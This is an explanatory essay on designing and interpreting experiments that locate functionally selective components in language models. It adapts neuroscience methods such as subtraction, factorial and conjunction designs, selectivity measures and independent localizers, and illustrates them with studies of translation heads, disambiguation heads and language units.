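Gauthier's most general complaint is that much of the evidence for a face area describes a phenomenon without explaining it. The 1997 study showed that a patch of cortex responds more to faces than to several other things. Later work made the description more precise by using more images and measuring smaller patches, and eventually single cells. But a cell that responds only to faces could have become that way through genetic instructions or a lifetime of looking at people, and a higher selectivity score does not favor either explanation.

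To choose between such explanations, researchers need evidence that the explanations predict differently, and studies of infants and heredity provide some. A 2017 study by Kanwisher and colleagues found no visual area that was more active for faces than for objects in babies aged four to six months, and other groups found no stable FFA even in children aged five to eight. The ability to recognize faces is highly heritable, but the FFA's activity apparently is not. Gauthier takes these findings as support for the explanation based on experience, but grants that the area's location is so similar from person to person that something must constrain it. According to Gauthier, Kanwisher also writes in her retrospective that nobody yet knows whether genes or experience determine the response.

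These findings are evidence about how the area developed, which is a separate question from what it does now. Experience could build an area that then handles only faces, in which case Gauthier would be right about its origin and Kanwisher about its present use. The expertise account makes claims about both, and evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other. The absence of a face area in infants is consistent with a purely face-specific area in adults, but a response to cars in car experts is hard to reconcile with one.

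More tests on the original task cannot settle what an attention head does either. It is better to test a case in which the two explanations predict different results, as the bird and car study did. That study used the same pictures as the test for one group and the control for the other.

Both sides had mostly argued as if a cell had one function, which could be found by averaging its responses. The 2026 recordings complicate that assumption. When Shi and colleagues averaged over 170 milliseconds, the resulting axes mixed two different codes and hid the early agreement between faces and objects. A researcher who averages a head's activity over every token in a prompt could miss a similar change, for instance if the head does one thing while the model reads a question and another while it writes the answer.

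## Designing inputs that separate the task from the operation

Language model researchers can set up tests like the bird and car study more easily than neuroscientists can, because they write the inputs themselves. They can produce thousands of prompts in which a task and a suspected operation occur together, separately or not at all. By the late 1990s, neuroimaging researchers had four main designs for separating the two, and had argued at length about how each can mislead.

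### Subtraction

The oldest design comes from the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders (1818–1889), who wanted to know how long mental steps take. Phillips's course slides, *Experimental Design*, illustrate Donders's method with lights and buttons. People first press a button when any light comes on, then only when the light is green. The second task requires everything the first does, plus telling the colors apart, so the extra time should be how long that added step takes.

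Neuroscientists have applied the same logic to brain activity. To find regions involved in retrieving names, they scan people naming pictured objects, scan them again while they say "yes" to the same pictures, and subtract the second result from the first. The equivalent for an attention head is its average response on prompts that require some step, minus its average response on matched prompts that don't. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a carefully matched pair that neuroscientists use to locate regions involved in thinking about other minds. They compare stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories about pictures that contain false information. Both kinds of story include a false representation of the world, but only in the first kind is it someone's belief.

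Subtraction relies on an assumption called pure insertion, which is that adding a step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged. If A stands for the steps that both conditions share and B for the added step, then

$$R(A + B) - R(A) = \text{effect of } B + \text{effect of } B \text{ on } A$$

where $R$ is the response of a brain region or a head. Pure insertion sets the last term to zero. Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that this is wrong for the brain and gave an example. Part of the lower temporal lobe responds when people recognize an object. Retrieving the sound of a name does not activate that region by itself, but it greatly changes the region's response to objects. Subtracting viewing from naming would therefore reveal a difference there, and a researcher might conclude that the region retrieves names.

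We have no reason to expect pure insertion to hold in a transformer either. Any attention a head gives to an added instruction reduces its attention to other tokens. The instruction also changes the residual stream that every later layer reads. A head may therefore respond more strongly to a prompt that includes "check the answer" even if it plays no part in checking.

Subtraction also removes whatever the two conditions share, which may be the thing of interest. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* (2021) makes this point about tests of self-control in which people respond to most signals but must hold back on some. People's efficiency at gathering evidence on one kind of trial correlated at 0.73 with their efficiency on the other. One general ability apparently accounts for much of the performance in both conditions, and subtraction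 would mostly discard it. The same can happen with a head that matches tokens, which will seem irrelevant if the control prompts also require matching and will look like a verification head if they don't.

### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies two factors independently and tests every combination. Here, one factor is the task (T or some other task U), and the other is whether the prompt requires the suspected operation.

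| | Operation needed | Operation not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task T | $a$ | $b$ |
| Task U | $c$ | $d$ |

The average effect of the operation is $\frac{1}{2}[(a-b)+(c-d)]$. The interaction, $(a-b)-(c-d)$, measures how much that effect depends on the task. Pure insertion amounts to assuming that the interaction is zero, but here the researcher can measure it.

Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, considers a brain region that responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters, which researchers might label a "word-form area". The region might instead respond to any string of letters, and respond more strongly when the person is silently retrieving a pronunciation. An experimenter could test this by comparing letter strings with single letters, both when people name what they see and when they don't. If the region distinguishes words from other strings only when people are retrieving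 pronunciations, it is still a necessary part of the system for reading words, but Friston thinks "word-form area" would be too simple a name for it.

Earlier researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input, to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests, and took the probes' success as evidence that models represent whether someone is evaluating them. But test questions usually come in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and user requests usually don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a factorial design to vary purpose and format separately on Llama 3.1 8B, which included rewriting real user requests as benchmark questions. A probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of those rewritten requests as evaluations. It classified almost none that way when she rewrote the requests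 in a formal academic tone but left them free-form, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

She then trained a probe on all four combinations, and its error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This result is harder to interpret because all the conversational test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, and the new probe may have learned to recognize that collection. Crossing two factors separates them from each other, but not from a third factor that varies with one of them.

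### Conjunction designs

It is often impossible to find a control task that lacks the operation but is otherwise identical. Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive conjunction*, proposed using several imperfect controls instead. A conjunction design has at least two pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair may differ in many ways, as long as the process of interest is the only difference that all the pairs share. In their example, people named words, objects, letters or colors, and each naming task had its own baseline. In every pair, four areas were more active during naming than during the baseline, including one at the base of the left temporal lobe.

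For a head that may detect repetition, one pair of inputs could be a piece of code that reuses a variable name and a similar piece that introduces a new one. Another could be a recipe that mentions flour twice and one that mentions flour and then sugar. Code and recipes have little else in common, so a head that responds more to the repeating member of both pairs probably responds to repetition. *Interference during the retrieval of arithmetic and lexico-semantic knowledge modulates similar brain regions* (2019) used similar pairs for arithmetic and words. In both tasks, some wrong answers were tempting because they were related to the question, while others were unrelated. The study tested which brain regions responded more to the tempting answers in both tasks.

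Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, found that researchers often misread a popular test included in two versions of a standard software package. They took a significant result to mean that all of the comparisons showed an effect, when it meant only that at least one did. To conclude that all of them do, each comparison must be significant by itself, so the p-value for the conjunction is the largest of the individual ones. If a head's p-values are 0.001 for translation, 0.40 for summaries and 0.35 for code, the conjunction has a p-value of 0.40. Someone who misread the test could call a head general when it responds only in translation.

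A conjunction also doesn't show whether the operation works the same way in each task. A head could pass every comparison and still respond five times as strongly in translation as elsewhere. For this reason, *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) recommends a factorial design, in which the conjunction identifies what the tasks share and the interactions identify what is specific to each.

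### Parametric designs

A parametric design varies the amount of something over several steps. In one experiment that Friston describes, people saw words for between 150 and 750 milliseconds. The response in part of the visual cortex rose with duration, but by less and less. This ruled out a simple proportional response, but the flattening still had two possible explanations. Attention might boost the response to very brief words, or the response might weaken while a word stays in view.

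For a language model, one could vary how many times a name has already appeared, from zero to five. If a head registers only whether an item is a repeat, its response should jump between zero and one earlier appearances and then stay level, whereas the response of a head that tracks how often the item has appeared should keep rising. Comparing only "repeated" with "not repeated" would not distinguish the two.

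Phillips notes that this design avoids the search for a perfect baseline but works only for quantities that come in degrees. It also can't reveal an effect that is the same at every step. The slope may depend on the task, which is a reason to combine the design with a factorial one. In another of Friston's examples, people either repeated a letter they heard or came up with a word beginning with it, at various rates. As the rate increased, activity in part of the temporal lobe rose when they repeated letters and fell when they came up with words. Testing only one of these tasks would have led to a wrong description of that region.

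### Building the prompts

All four designs need the same raw material, and it helps to prepare it in this order:

1. List what the task demands of the model.
2. Find another task that needs the suspected operation.
3. Find a version of the original task that the model can do without it.
4. Match the prompts in length, format, difficulty and answer tokens.

He et al. warn that researchers who skip the task analysis risk misunderstanding what the system is doing. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) began with such an analysis, dividing translation into writing in the target language and preserving the meaning of the source. Their prompts contained five example translations and no instructions. They removed the information about the target language by replacing the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. They removed the correspondence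 in meaning by replacing the example translations with unrelated sentences in the target language. They then patched each head's average activation from intact prompts into the altered ones to see which heads restored the correct next word.

Of the heads that ranked in the top 5% for either demand, only about 13% did so for both. The team called the two groups "language heads" and "translation heads". The small overlap is good evidence that the model handles the two demands separately. However, both kinds of altered prompt are variations on translation, so a head that carries meaning from a source text into whatever the model writes would also have counted as a translation head. Only a different task that needs the same operation, such as summarizing, could reveal this.

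A version of the original task that doesn't require the operation is often harder to find, because the operation may be the obvious way to do the task. One approach is to give the model another way to get the operation's result. For example, if a head may be looking up a word earlier in the text, the researcher can delete the word and leave enough clues for the model to infer it.

Matching deserves as much care as the choice of tasks. Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025), in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, recommend making control conditions as similar as possible to the main condition, and argue that no control suits every experiment. They particularly criticize comparing a task with rest, because a resting person is always thinking about something. Using random text or an empty prompt as a baseline for a language model has much the same problem.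 An attention head always attends to some tokens, so its response to random text is not a neutral baseline.

Devbunova's test questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests only 113, so a probe could have separated them by length alone. To match them, she sorted the test questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of requests from each band. The program that rewrote requests as multiple-choice questions also sometimes filled in an answer. With those answers present, the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, and the figure rose to 94–95% after she removed the answers. The stray answers had hidden much of the effect of format, which shows that poor matching can conceal a real difference as well as produce false positives.

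Difficulty is best matched by the model's results, for example by choosing prompts for each condition so that the model gives the correct answer about the same probability. The answer tokens should also match, because a head may respond to the word the model is about to write. If the answer is always "yes" in one condition and a noun in the other, that could explain any difference between them. The prompts used to choose a head should not be used to test it, for the same reason that Kanwisher's team measured the face area with fresh pictures. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) selects heads on one set of conversations and measures them on another.

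### An invented example: a head found during translation

The head and all the numbers in this example are invented. A team is studying a model that translates French into English. When the model is about to write "house", one head responds strongly and attends to "maison". Real heads do something similar. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "source heads" for heads that focus on source-language words during translation. The team wants to know whether its head is dedicated to translation or performs a more general operation, reading the word in a source text that corresponds to the next word of the output (the "aligned word").

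The team crosses the task (translate or summarize) with the aligned word (present or absent). Every source text has one blank.

| | Aligned word present | Aligned word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Le médecin a vendu sa maison, qui avait cinq ____ et un jardin. | Le médecin a vendu sa ____, qui avait cinq chambres et un jardin. |
| Summarize | The doctor had a house with five ____ and a garden, and has now sold it. | The doctor had a ____ with five bedrooms and a garden, and has now sold it. |

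In all four conditions, the output so far is "The doctor sold his" and the next word should be "house". When "house" is missing from the source text, the model can still infer it because the text mentions a garden and bedrooms. All four conditions include the blank, so the ones without "house" don't look unusual. The English source avoids the phrase "sold his house", which would let an induction head copy the answer.

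The team measures the size of the head's output at the last token before "house", on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages over many such texts. It can't use attention to the aligned word, because in half the conditions there is no aligned word to attend to. Suppose the results are:

| | Present | Absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Summarize | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

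$$(0.82 - 0.20) - (0.78 - 0.18) = 0.62 - 0.60 = 0.02$$

The aligned word raises the response by about the same amount in both tasks. This favors a general operation. Now suppose the summaries had given 0.22 with the word present and 0.20 with it absent:

$$(0.82 - 0.20) - (0.22 - 0.20) = 0.62 - 0.02 = 0.60$$

The word would then matter almost only in translation, which is evidence for a dedicated component. Its average effect in this second case would be (0.62 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.32, and a reader who saw only this average might conclude that the head responds moderately to aligned words in general. The translation results are the same in both cases, so only the results on summaries distinguish them.

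An interaction needs more data than a simple difference because it combines the noise from four averages. If single responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 and each condition has 100 independent prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.025 and the interaction has one of

$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.025^2} = 0.05$$

The 95% interval around 0.02 then runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. That easily excludes 0.60, but the head could still be slightly specialized for translation.

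The choice of scale also matters. If a head's response goes from 0.40 to 0.80 in one task and from 0.10 to 0.20 in another, the interaction is 0.30 when effects are measured as differences, even though the response doubles in both tasks. The researcher should decide whether to compare differences or ratios before seeing the data.

One mismatch in the example is unavoidable because translation changes the language. A summary can match the language of the source or the language of the answer, but not both. The English summaries match the answer, so the team could add French summaries of French texts, which match the source, and require the head to respond to the aligned word in both kinds of summary. That would be a small conjunction design inside the factorial one. Even if the head met this requirement, the team would know only that it isn't restricted to translation. It might respond to aligned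 words or to any noun relevant to the current sentence, and separating those possibilities would take another pair of conditions.

Evidence from real models mostly points toward shared machinery. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, looked for heads that make a correct translation more likely when the prompt contains the matching source sentence than when it contains a different one. The most influential of these heads also strongly affected whether the model produced grammatical sentences within one language. Results in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) seem to conflict with this. Removing a direction in the model's activations that carries the translation task made translations worse but changed scores on a range of other benchmarks by at most 1–2 points. The two results are compatible if those benchmarks, which mostly involve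 choosing between given answers, don't need the operation, because removing either a general component or a dedicated one would then leave the scores unchanged.

### Heads that link ambiguous words to their context

Rivière and Trott (2025) apply several of these ideas in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which studies how two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, handle words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" back to the word that settles its meaning, and whose attention to it increased during training as the model got better at distinguishing the meanings. In the small model, the strongest was head 2 in layer 3, which gave an average of 76% of its attention to that word.

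In all the original sentences the informative word came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would also have qualified. Rivière and Trott tried three manipulations:

- They subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the informative word.
- They inserted a nearly meaningless phrase, as in "friendly kind of lamb", so that the informative word was no longer adjacent.
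- They changed the informative word's part of speech, for example by using a verb, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case".

Head 2 passed the subtraction test because it attended more to informative words than to previous tokens in general, and the difference was still significant at the end of training. But after the insertion, it attended mainly to "of", the new previous token. The subtraction compared nouns that follow a modifier with all other tokens, so a head could pass without tracking meaning if it attended to the previous token most strongly in phrases like "marinated lamb". Head 1 kept attending to the informative word across the inserted phrase, but neither head did well when the part of speech changed. In a later layer, mostly separate groups of heads attended to informative verbs and to informative nouns.

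The larger model had much more robust heads. Eleven passed the subtraction test, and several kept attending to the informative word when a phrase was inserted or the word's part of speech changed. Head 14 in layer 1 passed all three tests. Rivière and Trott tentatively suggest that a bigger model has more room for abstract functions, while the small model's heads perform simpler operations that happen to help with ambiguity.

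Removing the heads gave less clear results. In the small model, disabling the chosen heads reduced the model's agreement with human judgments of meaning by about a fifth more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. In the larger model, the effect was about 30 times smaller in absolute terms, and it was absent in the layer that represented meanings best. Other heads may perform the same function there, so the weak effect doesn't show that the robust heads are unimportant. Rivière and Trott measured these effects only on the original sentences, because they had no human judgments for the altered ones.

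Rivière and Trott acknowledge that their study leaves open whether head 14 is a "disambiguation head". Their tests varied the position and grammar of the informative word, but every target word was ambiguous, so a head that connects any noun with whatever describes it would pass them all. They propose comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", because "pork", unlike "lamb", always means meat.

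A factorial version would add a modifier that doesn't resolve the ambiguity, such as "expensive", which can describe lamb as an animal or as meat. If a head is selective for ambiguity, it should attend to "marinated" much more than to "expensive" after "lamb", and this gap should shrink or disappear after "pork". If the head links nouns to their modifiers, the pattern should be about the same for both nouns.

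### How a control can mislead

The most familiar problem is that the tasks being compared differ in difficulty. The human brain has a "multiple demand" network that becomes active during many kinds of demanding task, so almost any comparison of a hard task with an easy one will reveal it. Language models may have similar components. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports 586 units in an artificial network that responded more to multi-step arithmetic than to questions about stories, and compares them to the multiple demand network. But because arithmetic and stories differ in subject as well as difficulty, these units might respond to hard problems of every kind or only to arithmetic. Testing them on easy arithmetic and hard questions about stories would distinguish the two possibilities.

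A control may also use the operation when the researcher thinks it doesn't. Phillips gives the example of people who have been asked only to say "yes" to a picture and silently name it anyway. In the translation example, suppose some of the English texts with a blank still contained the word "home". The head could read that instead, and its response in the absent condition of the summary task might rise from 0.18 to 0.70. The interaction would become

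$$(0.82 - 0.20) - (0.78 - 0.70) = 0.62 - 0.08 = 0.54$$

and the team would conclude that a perfectly general head was dedicated to translation. It could catch the error by looking at the four averages separately, because a response of 0.70 where the operation supposedly has nothing to work on is a warning sign.

An unfamiliar format can lead to the same wrong conclusion. If the model doesn't recognize the summary prompts as requests for a summary, it may continue the text in some other way, which wouldn't require the head to read the aligned word. The averages could then easily be 0.22 and 0.20, the pattern that favors a dedicated component. So before interpreting a low response, the researcher should check that the model performs the control task, and should try the task in several formats. A high response is more reliable evidence, because a badly designed prompt can weaken a head's response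 in many ways but is much less likely to produce, by accident, a strong response that appears and disappears with the aligned word.

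## Measuring how selective a component is

Once the prompts are ready, the researcher measures the component's selectivity, which is how much more it responds to one class of inputs than to others. The class may be a kind of content, such as faces, or a kind of task, such as checking an answer. Researchers commonly use several measures, which can give the same component very different scores.

### Six measures

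In the table, $A$ is the class of interest and $B$ is whatever the researcher compares it with. $\mu$ is an average response, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the responses, and $r$ is the response to a single item.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response ratio | $\mu_A / \mu_B$ | How many times stronger the average response to $A$ is |
| Class selectivity index | $(\mu_A - \mu_B) / (\mu_A + \mu_B)$ | The same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1 |
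| d-prime | $(\mu_A - \mu_B) / \sqrt{(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/2}$ | How far apart the averages are, relative to the spread of single responses |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | $P(r_A > r_B) + \frac{1}{2}P(r_A = r_B)$ | How often a random item from $A$ gets a stronger response than a random item from $B$ |
| Precision | active items in $A$ / all active items | How often an input belongs to $A$ when the component is active |
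| Probe selectivity | accuracy on the real task − accuracy on a control task | How much better a probe does with real labels than with random ones |

Brain-imaging studies often report selectivity as a ratio of responses. For example, the face area responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. Some studies report a difference instead. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) scores a voxel's selectivity for language as its response to sentences minus its response to strings of non-words. A difference depends on the units of measurement, while a ratio becomes unstable when the comparison response is close to zero.

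Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience for artificial networks, taking $A$ to be the class with the highest average response. The index rescales the ratio, so a ratio of $R$ becomes $(R-1)/(R+1)$, and a response twice as strong gives 0.33. The index works only for responses that can't be negative, because averages of 9 and −1 would give 1.25, above the intended maximum of 1. An attention head outputs a vector, so one can use the vector's length, which is never negative.

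d-prime differs from a significance test, and confusing the two can make weak selectivity look strong. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports d-primes of 1.39 for language units, 0.54 for units that prefer demanding problems and 0.15 for units that prefer stories about other minds. All three groups had t-values above 25, and the highest t-value belonged to the middle group. If responses follow a normal distribution with equal spread, a d-prime of 0.15 corresponds to an AUC of 0.54. A random story about a false belief would then get a stronger response than a random control story 54% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. The t-test shows only that the average difference across some 600 units is reliably above zero.

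The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of $A$ items above a threshold against the share of $B$ items above it, at every threshold. An area under the curve (AUC) of 0.5 means that the responses don't separate the classes. Precision, by contrast, depends on one chosen threshold and on how common the class is.

Probe selectivity describes the probe, not the activations. A powerful probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing the label for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word is randomly assigned a fixed label. "Dog" might always be category 17 and "runs" always category 4, so the probe can learn the labels only word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe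 identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random categories with 92%, its selectivity is 5 points, and memorization could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and gives better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Even a very selective probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

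### Two units with an index of 0.8

Suppose a unit's average response is 9 to butterflies and 1 to everything else:

$$\frac{9 - 1}{9 + 1} = 0.8$$

Very different units could have these averages. Unit X responds with between 8 and 10 to every butterfly and between 0 and 2 to all other pictures. Unit Y responds with 90 to one in ten butterflies, 10 to one in ten of the other pictures, and 0 to everything else. Both have an index of 0.8, but X has an AUC of 1 and Y has an AUC of 0.505, because Y's response is 0 for nine in ten butterflies and for nine in ten of the other pictures.

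The problem doesn't show up in precision either. With a threshold of 50, every picture that activates Y is a butterfly, so Y's precision is 100%. The problem does show up in recall, the share of butterfly pictures that activate Y above the threshold, which is 10%.

### Base rates and reverse inference

A unit that is either active (1) or inactive (0) might be active on 90% of the items in some class and 10% of all others. Its averages are then 0.9 and 0.1, so its index is again 0.8. Its AUC is 0.9, and its precision is 90% on a test set with equal numbers of items from inside and outside the class.

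Suppose, however, that the class makes up only 1% of the inputs the model meets in use. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 belong to the class, and the unit is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 990 of the other 9,900. When it is active, the chance that the input belongs to the class is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} = 8.3\%$$

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack analyzed this problem in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). An imaging experiment normally shows that a region becomes active when people perform some mental process. Researchers often then reason backward, from activity in the region to the presence of the process, which Poldrack calls reverse inference. He showed that its strength follows from Bayes' rule:

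$$\frac{P(\text{process} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{no process} \mid \text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})} \times \frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{no process})}$$

For the unit above, the first fraction on the right is 9 and the second is 1/99, which gives odds of 1 to 11, or 8.3%. Poldrack used a database of published imaging experiments to estimate the first fraction for language and Broca's area, a region long associated with language. It was only about 2.3, which is low for such a well-known association. Someone who gave an experiment a 50% chance of involving language could therefore raise that estimate to about 69% on learning that the area was active. Both figures depend on which experiments are in the database.

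Naming a component after a task encourages reverse inference. Someone who sees the "verification head" become active will tend to conclude that the model is verifying something. To justify that conclusion, they need to know how often the head is active when the model is not verifying, and how common verification is in the text they are studying. An experiment in which half the prompts involve verification gives a poor estimate of either.

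For a rare class, testing a component on many kinds of input outside the class is much more useful than collecting more examples from within it. If the unit were active on every item in the class instead of 90%, the 8.3% would rise only to 9.2%. If it were active on 1% of the other inputs instead of 10%, the figure would rise to 48%.

### The butterfly detector

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real unit with the same defects. They studied AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, using 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object. By that standard, unit fc6.1199 detects Monarch butterflies, because 59 of its top 60 images are Monarchs.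 Its class selectivity index is 0.92. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 are less than 5% of the total, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of the Monarchs.

A lower threshold picks out more Monarch butterflies but also more of the other images. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest "informedness", which is the share of Monarch images that score above the threshold minus the share of other images that do. The unit's informedness was 0.82. Yet according to their figures, over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. The paper calls this a false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of all non-Monarch images that score above the threshold, which can't exceed 18% here. The two figures differ so much because fewer than 0.2% of the photographs showed Monarchs.

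The measures also gave conflicting results across whole layers. Of 2,239 units in the next layer, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A unit that is inactive for most images has a very small comparison average, which pushes its index toward 1 even when it responds unreliably to its preferred class. Unit fc6.1199, for example, was inactive for about 83% of the photographs.

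Gale and colleagues conclude that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories. They grant that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. But "butterfly detector" would be misleading by any ordinary standard, because the unit doesn't respond strongly to most butterflies, and most of the images that activate it show something else.

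High selectivity can also result from a narrow choice of comparison classes. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) studied image networks divided into "experts", subnetworks that each process some of the images. One expert seemed selective for deer when they tested it on a collection with ten categories. When they then tested it on images of 1,854 kinds of object, it responded most strongly to grainy, finely textured pictures. The deer photographs happened to have that texture, and no formula could have revealed the expert's response to texture from the ten categories alone.

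### Selectivity and importance

A component that responds selectively to a class may still contribute little to the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network that reads handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. They point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, but they found similar results with mutual information, which counts information about several classes.

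Removing one unit at a time has a weakness, because a network may hold the same information in several units and lose little when one of them goes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how much selectivity a network learns in the first place. They trained image networks to minimize

$$\text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity index}$$

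so that a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In one network they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. In another, less selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the networks hadn't simply moved the same selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

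Later work has shown that the importance of class-selective units depends on the stage of training and the layer. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger image network through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Discouraging it from the start made the network less accurate, but discouraging it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. In the finished network's early and middle layers, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage, which makes sense because those layers have to produce the name of a class. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks with less class selectivity cope better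 with natural corruptions of their input.

Not every study agrees. Leavitt and Morcos review one in which removing groups of selective units suggested that selectivity is beneficial, and another in which language networks suffered more from losing units selective for linguistic features than from losing less selective ones. A third found that removing a selective unit can harm particular classes while others improve, so overall accuracy hides the effect. The harmed class was not always the one the unit preferred.

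A component might be important without being selective because it performs an operation that many tasks need. A unit that detects edges would help a network recognize teapots, dogs and butterflies, so it would have a class selectivity index near zero and yet be essential. The same goes for a head that matches tokens in every kind of text. Searching for heads that respond to one task more than others will tend to miss heads that perform general operations, and the heads it finds may not be the ones that matter most for the task.

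### Choosing and measuring with the same data

All of these measures are biased when researchers use the same data to choose a component and to measure it, because the score then includes the chance variation that helped get the component chosen. Neuroscientists call this circular selection or double dipping.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model has 131,072 units, each of which responds equally, on average, to two kinds of story. A researcher shows the model ten stories of each kind and picks the 1% of units with the highest t-values. If the responses are normally distributed, chance alone will give those units an average d-prime of about 1.35 on these stories, nearly as high as that of the language units described above. With 240 stories of each kind, the average would be about 0.24. On new stories, it would be zero in both cases.

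The class selectivity index can involve a milder version of the same problem. A researcher who defines the preferred class as the one that scored highest will find one for every unit, even units that have no preference, because with 1,000 classes, one is bound to score highest.

The remedy is to choose the components with a separate set of inputs used only for that purpose, called an independent localizer, as in the face area experiments. For language models, the prompts used for measurement should differ from the localizer's prompts in wording as well as in names and numbers. If every prompt contains the question "Is this answer correct?", a head that responds to the word "correct" will pass the test however many new prompts are used. An independent localizer removes the effect of luck in choosing components, but it does not remove confounds such as a difference in difficulty.

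### Language units

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied a localizer from neuroscience to language models. Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by comparing its responses to sentences and to strings of non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". The team gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. For every unit (here, one number in the residual stream after a given layer), they computed a t-value for the difference between its responses to the two sets. They called the top 1% of units the model's language network.

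They then measured these units' responses to new sentences and non-words, to avoid testing the units on the same data used to select them. They also tested other kinds of input, including scrambled sentences, grammatical sentences with invented content words, arithmetic, computer code and random characters. Averaged over ten models, the units responded most strongly to real sentences, as the brain's language areas do, while randomly chosen units showed a different pattern. Removing even just the top 0.125% of language units seriously harmed performance on three sets of language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

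Comparing ordinary sentences with scrambled sentences and invented words helps rule out a response to any string of characters. But ordinary sentences are more predictable than scrambled ones and more familiar than invented words, and either property could raise a unit's response. Adding grammatical sentences that make no sense and highly predictable sequences that aren't language, such as the numbers from 1 to 50, would help separate these explanations from a response to language itself.

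Random units are also a weak comparison for judging the damage. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that disturbing them severely damages a model's performance whatever the task. They argue that comparing activations is likely to pick out these units because their values are so large. Large values alone wouldn't have this effect, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But these units might still end up in the top 1% for other reasons, and comparing with random units can't show whether they did. A better comparison would be units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

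AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. But a model without its language units can't interpret a prompt, so it fails every task given in words. Removing these units therefore can't show whether they are dedicated to language or perform operations that all text processing needs.

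A narrower contrast comes closer to isolating one operation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones, so both contain real words in sentence form. It repeats the search for each grammatical phenomenon to test whether different kinds of agreement involve the same units, and reports that they do.

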